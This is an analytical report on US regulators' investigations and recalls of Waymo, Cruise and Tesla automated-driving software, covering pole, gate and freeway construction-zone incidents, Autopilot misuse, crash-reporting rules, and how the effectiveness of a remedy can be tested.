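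By then there had been another such collision. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company explained that a car could hit a pole only if four conditions were all true:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and Waymo's map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
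- The perception software gave the pole a "low damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Koopman suspected in *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) that the car could have driven down the center of the same alley without trouble. If so, a test of ordinary driving in alleys would have missed the defect.

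Waymo updated its software to respond better to poles and added a hard edge to its map between each pole and the drivable surface. Since the defect required all four conditions, either change should have prevented this collision if it worked as intended. An engineer can check the map change almost as easily as a part number, by searching the map for poles without an edge, without driving anywhere. The search would miss any pole that Waymo had not mapped.

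Waymo was much vaguer about gates and chains. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), it attributed the collisions to how its system detected the object or responded to the detection, which covers most of what driving software does. It left the cause field empty and described the remedy only as "a new software update". Waymo had been working on the problem before the inquiry began, and its series of improvements ended with a release that reached the fleet between November 7 and December 26, 2024.

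Waymo's filing covers 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. The last was on December 11, during the staged release, and Waymo did not say which software that car was running. The Austin school bus violations of November 2025 raise the same question of which software the cars were running.

The filing lists no such collision in the almost 20 weeks between the end of the release and the recall. At least ten of the 16 collisions happened in the 41 weeks up to December 11. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have hit about five more barriers before the recall, and the chance of hitting none would have been about 1%. This is fairly good evidence that the update worked, provided that Waymo's list ran up to the filing date. The company did not specify whether it did. Waymo claimed only that the release had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these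 collisions.

### What the recalls left out

NHTSA closed the inquiry without further action. It cited the two recalls and its own analysis of the available data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). Both *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* and Asianet Newsable's *US regulator closes probe into Waymo vehicles* (2025) give a final count of 367 incidents.

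In its two recall filings, Waymo described 17 collisions, one with a pole and 16 with barriers. If all 17 are among the 109 crashes that NHTSA counted, neither filing describes the other 92. Some of those may have involved other poles, which the first remedy would cover. Others probably involved parked vehicles, which NHTSA had listed when it opened the inquiry. Another 258 incidents involved no crash. NHTSA may have had good reasons not to seek a recall for any of these, such as trivial damage or the lack of a common cause, but the press accounts of the closure do not give them.

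In its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA requested the data needed for a proper comparison, namely each car's monthly mileage in each area and the number of incidents in the same months. These figures were more useful than the lifetime totals it later requested in the school bus case, but they ended in June 2024, four months before the release that Waymo named as the remedy for collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA would have needed newer figures to judge that release, and most likely got them from Waymo during their discussions.

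The agency also asked for all of Waymo's relevant tests and simulations. Neither the letters nor the press reports on the closure mention any test that NHTSA ran itself.

### Cruise's hard braking

NHTSA opened the Cruise inquiry after three crashes in which a Cruise car braked suddenly and the vehicle behind ran into it. Each Cruise car had a safety driver on board. The agency also looked into cars that had stopped and become stuck in the road.

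In its closing document, also titled *Investigation* (2024), NHTSA counted 7,632 times that Cruise's software braked hard. It selected these by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so many of the cars may have had a good reason to brake, such as a child in the road. NHTSA concluded that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes, and four of those crashes injured someone outside a car, such as a cyclist or pedestrian.

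Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists three possible causes of the hard braking: the software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, the sensors could become less precise at such short range, or the software could react to a supposed danger ahead. Cruise had corrected these faults through many updates to perception, prediction and planning during 2023 and early 2024, so the remedy could not be checked by comparing a single release with the one before it.

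Cruise did not want to file the recall. It had shown NHTSA data suggesting that unexpected braking was much less common in its cars than among human drivers, and that the updates had made it rarer still. In July 2024 NHTSA asked Cruise to file a recall based on the updates already made so that the agency could close the inquiry. Cruise wrote that it disagreed with the agency's conclusion but would file "in the interest of resolving PE22-014". NHTSA closed the case 11 days after the filing.

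NHTSA said it closed the hard-braking part of the Cruise inquiry because of the recall and its analysis of the data, which included figures from Cruise showing less hard braking after the updates. It did not publish those figures or mention any testing of its own. It had also collected information from five other operators of driverless cars, which it could compare with Cruise's data. NHTSA closed the part of the inquiry about stuck cars without a remedy because none of the incidents it reviewed had led to a crash or injury.

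It is unclear how much driving on public roads Cruise's figures reflect. Cruise described two presentations on its software improvements, on February 29 and May 9, 2024. Both took place during a pause in operations that began in October 2023, so any evidence they contained about the latest updates probably came from simulation or private tests. Cruise's cars returned to the road with safety drivers on May 14, about three months before NHTSA closed the case. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, so there was little later driving in which the problem could return.

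### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA learned of most of these collisions through its Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The agency first issued the order in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028.

Under the current rules, a company must report a crash if the automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A crash means a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. This includes impacts between other road users if the driverless car contributed to them, for example by braking.

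| Event | Report due |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs a tow | Within five days |
| A driverless car damages a gate, with no other vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month, however small the damage |
| Another car hits a driverless car from behind and causes $3,000 of damage | By the 15th of the next month |
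| Another car hits a driverless car from behind and causes $500 of damage, with none of the consequences in the first row | None |
| A driverless car illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone or anything | None |

Reports filed under the five-day deadline can quickly lead to an inquiry. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. The company reported the collision on January 28, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, according to the agency's *Investigation* (2026).

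The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold for less serious crashes. It also ended the duty to file a monthly report when there was nothing new and reduced duplicate reports of the same crash, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. These changes complicate comparisons over time. Minor rear-end crashes, which hard braking can cause, no longer have to be reported if the damage is below the threshold. A fleet's reported crashes could therefore have fallen after June 2025 even if its cars drove as before. Gate collisions are less affected because the threshold does not apply when the driverless car is the only vehicle involved.

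The reports also give crash counts but not rates, because companies don't have to provide their fleet size or mileage. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Without the version, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a crash happened before or after an update. Consumer Reports (2026) argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

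Consumer Reports also objected that the duty to report begins only when a company has notice of a crash. Ford, for example, learned of a fatal crash involving its BlueCruise driver assistance two weeks afterward, from a social media post. This is less of a problem for robotaxis, which send their operators much more data. Consumer Reports raised these objections when NHTSA sought to extend the reporting program for three years, a proposal that drew fourteen comments (NHTSA, 2026).

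The order does not prevent the agency from investigating incidents without a crash, but investigators have to find them some other way. The first information request in the Waymo inquiry listed 31 incidents, 20 of which came from required reports. For the other 11, NHTSA linked to Reddit, X, YouTube and Instagram. One link was to a YouTube video of the utility pole crash, for which the agency did not yet have a report number.

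### Easier remedies to judge

Because companies must report gate collisions, NHTSA could expect to learn of new ones after the update without relying on bystanders. A company could still fail to notice or report a collision, but it would risk a fine. No similar duty covers the school bus violations, and Austin's cameras filled only part of this gap.

Poles and gates are also easier to test with than school buses. A pole doesn't move or react to the car, so engineers can approach it repeatedly from different angles and replay a recorded approach without modeling how other road users would respond. Gates can open and chains can be hard to see, but neither requires the car to predict what a bus driver will do.

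Hard braking happens in traffic, which is much harder to reproduce. But a car's instruments record every occurrence, whether or not the software understood the situation, and there were thousands of events to count. If a fleet brakes hard 4,000 times over some distance and 3,600 times over the same distance with new software, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The six violations in six weeks in Austin were too few to support such a conclusion.

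A count of hard braking includes necessary stops, so it would also fall if the software reacted too weakly to real dangers. Investigators would therefore need to check that front-end collisions had not increased. Illegal school bus passes are a better measure in this respect, because fewer of them is always an improvement.

### What a closure does not certify

After the Waymo inquiry ended, Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025) told the law firm's clients that the agency had found "no systemic safety violations". That claim goes further than the grounds reported in the press, which were the recalls and data analysis. The firm also cited 22 incidents and no injuries, which were the figures from the start of the inquiry rather than the end.

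When NHTSA closes a preliminary evaluation after a recall, it has decided not to pursue the suspected defect further for now. It has not approved the new software or set a maximum failure rate. In the Cruise case, it reserved the right to act again "if warranted by new circumstances". NHTSA's *Investigation* records that the agency had also closed a separate inquiry, into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, after a recall.

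NHTSA accepted a reduction in hard braking without requiring Cruise to eliminate it, and it accepted company data as part of the proof. Waymo could cite both closures as precedents and argue for the same standard in the school bus query. However, NHTSA already knows of many school bus incidents after the update, whereas in the gate case the last collision in Waymo's filing happened before the update had reached every car.

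The closure of an inquiry is also little evidence about later software. NHTSA's gate inquiry was broad enough to include likely traffic violations of any kind, but the agency closed it less than four weeks before Waymo's faulty school bus release, dated August 20, 2025, so it could not have examined that release.

Construction zones were a known problem from the 2024 document that opened the inquiry, but neither of the two recalls addressed them. According to NHTSA, Waymo's June 2026 recall concerned software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone. The cause may have differed from that of the earlier incidents, but the inquiry's closure in 2025 had not ruled out this kind of behavior.

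## Waymo's flooded road and freeway construction recalls of 2026

In spring 2026 Waymo found defects in how its cars handled flooded roads and freeway construction zones. It had no software fix ready for either, so it first restricted where and when the cars could drive. This can be quick, because an operator can keep its cars away from the conditions that trigger a fault without understanding the fault itself. Waymo restricted driving on the same day as the flood event, whereas in the school bus case it took 56 days from the first known event to finish updating its fleet.

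A restriction does not fix the software, however, and the company will eventually want to lift it. Waymo's cars returned to freeways in June, but by November they had again entered closed lanes, and California had barred them from its freeways.

| | Flooded roads, 26E026 | Construction zones, 26E035 | Closed freeway lanes, 26E086 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to NHTSA in 2026 | May 1 | June 12 | November 19 |
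| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Generation of driving system | Fifth and sixth | Fifth | Fifth and sixth |
| Known events | 1 | At least 13 | 11 |
| Interim restriction | Limits based on weather and maps | No driverless freeway trips | No driverless freeway trips |
| Final remedy | None published by early December | Software update, June 16–29 | In development |

### Slowing for a flood without stopping

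On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but drove on at a lower speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). TTNews reported that the incident happened in San Antonio.

The car had detected the water, so the error was in how the software responded. Waymo said the defect affected only "higher speed roadways" and left the field for its cause blank. The software may have given too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind if the car stopped in fast traffic.

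The same day, Waymo used "weather-related operational controls" and changes to the cars' maps to further limit the conditions in which a car might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Such controls could, for example, stop trips in part of a city when forecasters expect heavy rain, and a map change could remove a low-lying road from the available routes. Waymo did not list the roads or say how much rain triggers a limit.

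All 3,791 vehicles had these limits on April 20, 11 days before Waymo reported the recall. The company described the recalled component as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". By that definition, a car stopped being defective once Waymo restricted its routes, even though it would still drive into a flood if it encountered one.

NHTSA did not treat the restriction as a complete remedy. In its letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency wrote "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report. Waymo had called the restriction interim and said it was developing a final remedy.

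About a month after the San Antonio event, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributed the suspension to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas. If any of those cars entered the water after April 20, the limits had failed to keep them away. Even if none did, suspending service in four cities suggests that Waymo did not trust the narrower limits in severe storms. Forecasters can rarely predict a flash flood street by street, and a car that encountered an unexpected one would still have the original fault.

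NHTSA does not appear to have published an amended report by early December, almost seven months after its letter. Waymo may still be working on the software, or it may have installed an update without amending the filing. Because the recalled vehicles have no outside owners to complain, NHTSA is the only party likely to press for a final remedy.

### Past the ramp signs and between the cones

Waymo described 13 entries into construction zones in the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One entry on April 11 and five on April 19 were in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane into an active construction area.

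Waymo said its software had failed to recognize the construction zone "and/or" had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car might, for instance, steer between two cones to get away from a truck. Better recognition would not help a car that had recognized the zone and entered it anyway, so an investigator would want to know how many of the 13 entries had each cause, which the filing does not give.

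After the Phoenix events, Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced "operational mitigations" that improved its awareness of closures. Waymo did not say which cities the restriction covered or when it ended. Its cars were on Bay Area freeways on May 18, so it had either lifted the restriction by then or never applied it there. If it had lifted the restriction, the mitigations did not prevent the next seven entries. Better information about closed ramps in Phoenix would have done little to help a car already on a freeway when it reached a row of cones.

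The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19, this time until engineers had identified and addressed the root causes. SFist reported that the suspension covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Passengers could not take a Waymo to San Francisco's airport by freeway over the holiday weekend.

### The return to the freeway in June

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8. In the June 17 report, the company promised software that would avoid construction zones and detect when a car was inside one. NHTSA's same-day letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), describes the remedy as "currently under development", although Waymo had begun installing it on June 16.

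Waymo described the final remedy in an amended report, which NHTSA received on July 2. It has both software and operational parts:

- The software recognizes freeway construction zones better and gives them more priority over other freeway hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo's operations identify planned construction zones better and reduce the chance that a car enters one.
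- Remote assistance can do more if a car enters a zone anyway.

One incident may have prompted the better response to emergency vehicles. In May, a couple in San Francisco were riding in a Waymo that sped through a freeway construction zone while police chased it, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

Waymo began resuming freeway driving on June 25, 37 days after the committee's decision, and finished updating its driverless fleet on June 29. The company did not say that the first cars to return already had the update, although it would have been strange to send out cars without it.

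The amended report contains no evidence that the cars were ready to return, such as test results or a count of construction zones they had passed correctly, and no standard that the software had to meet. The committee had tied the return to finding the root causes, but the field for the cause is still empty. Waymo may have had good evidence, but it did not need to show it to NHTSA before sending cars back, because it had imposed the restriction itself and could lift it when it chose.

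### Highway 101 and the November order

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic by driving slowly in front of it. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it.

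The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits that driverless cars need in the state, barred Waymo on November 11 from running driverless cars on any California freeway. It made the order public six days later. The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

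Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman as saying that Waymo's freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, Groveman added that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" following the events of May 18.

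Waymo gave a milder explanation, attributing the stoppage to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" that it said had caused no injuries or collisions, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reported. That description understates a problem that had led to a recall five months earlier.

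According to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the areas outside California where it had offered them. It kept carrying passengers on other streets and testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

The suspension moves some trips onto city streets, where the cars encounter more pedestrians and, at certain hours, more school buses. Investigators comparing Waymo's incident rates before and after November 11 will need to account for this change in exposure.

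On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo had already corrected the hand signal defect but had no final fix for closed lanes, so it kept the cars off freeways.

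### Did the cars have the June remedy?

The cars near Burlingame very probably had the June remedy or newer software that included it. Waymo reported that every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the remedy by June 29, and that new vehicles receive the latest release.

It is not certain which generation of driving system the three cars had. The June recall covered only the fifth generation, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* points out that it left out Waymo's new Ojai vans, which use the sixth. The November recall over closed lanes covers both. If the three cars were sixth-generation vans, the June recall never covered them, and the same improvements may have worked differently with their sensors.

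Even if all three had the remedy, their entry into the closure does not show what caused it. The November filing, as quoted by Wilkins, describes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which overlaps with the failure to recognize construction zones in the June recall. The June update may have corrected only some of these failures, or a later release may have weakened the correction.

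The dates somewhat support the idea that something changed in the autumn. Wilkins reported that eight of the 11 entries in the new recall happened between October 1 and November 6, and the other three came later. No listed entry falls in the 14 weeks from late June to the end of September. The eight entries are probably not independent, because several cars may enter the same closure. But even if they came from only three separate closures, at a constant rate the chance of all three falling in the last five of the 19 weeks would be about 2%.

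This pattern could be due to a new release, a larger number of sixth-generation cars, more construction at night, or a slow return to freeways over the summer, when the cars would have met few closures. Waymo might also have listed only recent entries. Weekly counts of the closures the cars passed, broken down by software version, would help separate these explanations.

The last three entries are harder to place. According to Wilkins, Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. The DMV dates its three-car incident to November 5. There may have been two incidents with three cars each, or one of the dates may be wrong.

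If there were two incidents, Waymo's attempt to keep the cars away from closures failed within days. If there was only one and the DMV's date is right, the cars entered the closure before the update, so the incident is not evidence that the update failed.

### State permits and federal recalls

California must approve an area before driverless cars can carry passengers there, while NHTSA gives no comparable permission. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* states that the DMV approved a larger operational design domain, including San Diego and Sacramento, on November 21, 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission, which reviews passenger safety, approved Waymo's plan for the larger area almost nine months later, on August 14, 2026, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*.

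The DMV can narrow the permits it grants, and it acted six days after the incident on Highway 101, while NHTSA's preliminary evaluation of the school bus problem took almost 13 months. NHTSA has to show that a vehicle has a defect or that a remedy was inadequate, but the DMV only had to conclude that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was dangerous, whatever the cause. To resume that driving, Waymo has to convince the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

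The DMV has used this power before. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, it first negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet instead of stopping the company. In October 2023, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver in California. A company that depends on a permit has a strong reason to give the regulator complete evidence, probably stronger than the fear of a fine.

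The DMV's permit powers apply only within its state, so it could not order the suspensions in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo chose those itself and can end them without the DMV's agreement. Austin's school district has no permit powers and could only ask Waymo to pause during school travel hours, which Waymo refused to do. NHTSA acts more slowly, but its authority covers the whole country, and a recall leaves a public description of the defect and the remedy. The public knows about the DMV's order mainly from the department's statements to the press.

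### Checking a restriction and deciding when to lift it

A freeway ban is easy to check because other drivers could readily record a violation. One clear video of a Waymo on a California freeway with nobody at the wheel would be enough. An investigator would only need to rule out a test with a specialist in the driver's seat.

The flood limits are much harder for outsiders to check. Without the company's maps and weather thresholds, someone who sees a Waymo on a fast road in heavy rain can't tell whether it is breaking the limits or Waymo has judged that road safe. Waymo's suspension of all service in four cities was a cruder measure, but anyone there could see whether the company had kept to it.

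Checking that the cars are ready to return is harder still. The DMV's restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions". Potter reported that the department wants proof the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, and that it has given no timeline. No published numerical standard defines "effective" or "reliably".

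A clean record during the freeway ban will not show whether the fix works, because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, so Waymo needs other evidence. Engineers can set out cones on a test track, but road crews arrange them differently from night to night, and Waymo's June explanation suggests that some entries depended on another hazard nearby. Engineers can also replay the spring and autumn entries, along with many closures that the cars passed correctly.

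Freeway tests with specialists at the wheel provide the most realistic evidence. However, a specialist should take over before the car enters a closed lane, so engineers would have to simulate what the car would have done next. This simulation would have the same difficulties as replaying the school bus violations.

The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the mistake is. Suppose the old software entered one closed lane for every 1,000 it passed. By the rule of three, the new software would have to pass about 3,000 closures without a mistake to show that it was better. If 50 test cars each passed four closures a night, this would take 15 nights. Showing a tenfold improvement would take about 30,000 closures, or 150 nights. Passing the same few closures repeatedly would count for much less, since the cars might all handle one arrangement of cones correctly and fail at another.

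Waymo could also return in stages, for example with a few cars, or only where and when there is little roadwork. It might resume in Phoenix, Miami or Austin before the DMV allows it back in California. The DMV could then use evidence from driverless trips on real freeways, but road workers in those cities would bear the risk of any remaining fault.

The November 6 traffic break involved neither a closed lane nor an intersection where police were directing traffic, so neither of the recalls filed on November 19 clearly covers it. Waymo could complete both remedies to NHTSA's satisfaction and still have to show the DMV that its cars will stay behind a patrol car that is slowing traffic. By early December, neither the DMV nor Waymo appeared to have announced a date for driverless cars to return to California's freeways.

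## Tesla's Autopilot recall and the query into its remedy

In April 2024, two and a half years before the Waymo query, NHTSA opened a recall query into a much larger over-the-air remedy. Tesla had recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads, to change their Autopilot driver-assistance software. The query still appears to be open.

### A defect that involved the driver

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which steers. Together they count as Level 2 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, meaning they assist a driver who must supervise them constantly.

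Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls, the alerts and checks meant to keep the driver attentive, might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers. It does not describe the defect as a driving mistake by the car. If Autopilot fails to react to a parked fire truck, an attentive driver can still brake. The recall was about drivers who had stopped paying attention and whom the alerts had not made attentive again.

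Testing the code alone can't show that the remedy for this defect works, because the remedy depends on how drivers respond. The new software could issue every alert as designed while drivers ignored the alerts or learned to satisfy the checks without watching the road.

### The crashes behind the recall

NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles, and moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes its review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. The agency set aside 489, for example because there was too little data or another driver was at fault. It sorted the other 467 into three types:

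- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and usually left its lane almost at once.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, without realizing it, while cruise control kept the car moving.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact. In 59 of them, it was at least five seconds, enough time for a car at 70 mph to travel about 500 feet. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's reaction, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In one crash, in North Carolina in March 2023, a Tesla hit a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen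 both the bus and the child.

The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's attention requirements, so a driver could satisfy the monitoring and still miss a hazard that had been visible for ten seconds. A low number of alerts is therefore poor evidence that a driver was paying attention.

NHTSA investigators looked at how avoidable each crash was and compared Autopilot with other companies' systems. They did not base their case on a crash rate because Tesla did not know about every crash. The company receives data mainly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar explosive device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an airbag. The investigators found that Tesla was unusual in combining weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use very freely. In its closing document, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what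 it could do.

### What the update changed

Tesla filed the recall on December 12, 2023, and began sending the update at about the same time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, divides the remedy into five parts.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. If the driver then overrides the steering, cruise control also switches off and the car slows noticeably. |
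| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention just after switching Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers repeatedly stop paying attention | A one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced switch-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text placed higher up, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

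The software forces Autopilot off after three "strikes", which a driver can receive for ignoring an alert until it escalates or for frequent inattention. A driver would lose Autopilot for a week only after at least nine strikes, or 15 in some cars.

The update also did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, although Tesla designed basic Autosteer for highways without it. In July 2023 a Tesla in Warrenton, Virginia, had hit a truck turning across a rural highway, and someone died. Blocking Autopilot on such roads would have been much easier to verify than a stricter attention check, because a tester could drive on one and try to switch Autopilot on.

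Installation was fast for privately owned cars. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla counted 1,821,966 cars as remedied in its first report, or 90%, and 2,007,492 by the end of 2025, or 99%. The average completion rate for US vehicle recalls is about 66%. But Tesla's total includes cars whose owners never turned on the one-pull setting, so those cars have the software for that part of the remedy but not its protection.

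### Twenty crashes in updated cars

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation because of the recall and opened the query into the remedy. The query's opening document, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. All three crash types had occurred again, but the document lists no deaths or injuries.

| Crash type | Before the recall | After the update | Most relevant part of the remedy |
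|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) | Attention checks, alerts and suspensions |
| Loss of grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) | None directly |
| Autosteer switched off unknowingly | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) | One-pull setting, if the owner turned it on |

The 20 crashes show that the update did not end the problem, but not whether it made such crashes less frequent. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types in roughly the last year of the earlier review, or about 17 a month. After the recall, it counted 20 in four and a half months, or between four and five a month. This looks like a fall of about three quarters, but the agency called the later count preliminary. That count also left out crashes in cars that did not yet have the update, which Tesla was still installing during those months.

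Late reporting could also have made the count too low. By October 2025 NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports because the company had filed many of them months after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). If Tesla was filing as late in early 2024, some crashes in updated cars would have been missing from the count when the agency opened the recall query.

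The mix of crashes is not much more informative. If the update had mainly made drivers more attentive, crashes from loss of grip should have become a larger share of the total, because attention does less to prevent them. Their share was 30% after the update, against 31% in the whole earlier review and 43% in its last year. This doesn't suggest that drivers became more attentive, but the 30% is based on only six crashes and could easily be misleading.

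### NHTSA's own test and the optional setting

In this inquiry, unlike those into Waymo and Cruise, NHTSA is known to have tested the remedy itself. Staff at its Vehicle Research and Test Center covered the cabin camera and compared cars before and after the update. They found no difference in when the sequence of warnings began.

The result matters because drivers can cover the camera and some Teslas don't have one. If the software monitors attention more strictly only when it can see the driver's face, the drivers who most want to avoid monitoring can escape the stricter monitoring. But the test was narrower than some reports suggested. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reported that investigators could not find a difference between the warnings before and after the recall. NHTSA described this result only for the start of the warnings when the camera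 was obscured, so the warnings might have changed in cars with a clear view of the driver.

NHTSA's other main concern was the one-pull setting, which was off by default in cars that received the remedy over the air. Owners had to find it in a menu and turn it on. They could also turn it off again, and NHTSA's testers were able to change it while driving. Drivers who don't realize that a steering movement can leave cruise control running are unlikely to look for a setting that prevents it. The five later crashes of this type may therefore have happened in cars with the setting off. If so, they would be evidence against leaving the choice to owners, rather than against the setting itself.

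Tesla had also changed how sensitive the checks were just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and the period over which the software measured attention. NHTSA did not state whether this made the checks stricter or more lenient. It raised the change under the heading "Remedy Permanence" and planned to examine the reasons for it. A company that can improve a remedy wirelessly can also weaken it wirelessly without changing the recall's completion rate.

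Tesla had also released at least two related updates outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes from hydroplaning, in which a car loses its grip on standing water, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes that force a turn. NHTSA had pointed out both problems to Tesla before the recall and wanted to know why the company had left the updates out of it. The agency had raised a similar question in 2021, when Tesla changed Autopilot's response to emergency vehicles without filing a recall. The separate updates also make the recall's effect harder to measure. If crashes on wet roads became rarer in 2024, the hydroplaning update would be a more likely cause than the recall's larger on-screen text.

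### What NHTSA asked Tesla to supply

NHTSA sent Tesla 17 numbered requests on May 6, 2024. The most important ones would let the agency compare cars with and without the remedy during the same weeks.

| NHTSA's request | What investigators could do with it |
|---|---|
| Miles driven with Autopilot on, by month before the recall and by week after it, with and without the remedy | Calculate crash rates for both groups |
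| Miles driven without Autopilot | See whether drivers used Autopilot less after the update |
| Number of hands-on-wheel warnings for the same periods, with and without the remedy | See whether the update changed how often cars warned drivers |
| Strikes, forced switch-offs and suspensions by week | See whether repeated inattention became rarer |
| Number of cars with the one-pull setting on and off, by week | Measure how many drivers had that protection |
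| For each crash, the software version, the remedy status and the time since the last warning | Check whether the car had warned the driver in time |
| Any crash reduction Tesla had predicted for each part of the remedy, and how it calculated it | Compare the result with what Tesla expected |

The mileage data would have allowed a fairly powerful comparison. At the earlier rate of 17 crashes a month, a remedy that halved the risk would leave about 26 crashes in three months instead of 51, a drop that would rarely happen by chance.

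However, the cars without the remedy would not have been a perfect comparison group. About 209,000 cars had not received the update by Tesla's first quarterly report. Some may have been parked for long periods or had a poor connection, and Tesla had planned to update some cars later than others. Breaking the mileage down by model, year and hardware, as NHTSA requested, would partly solve this problem.

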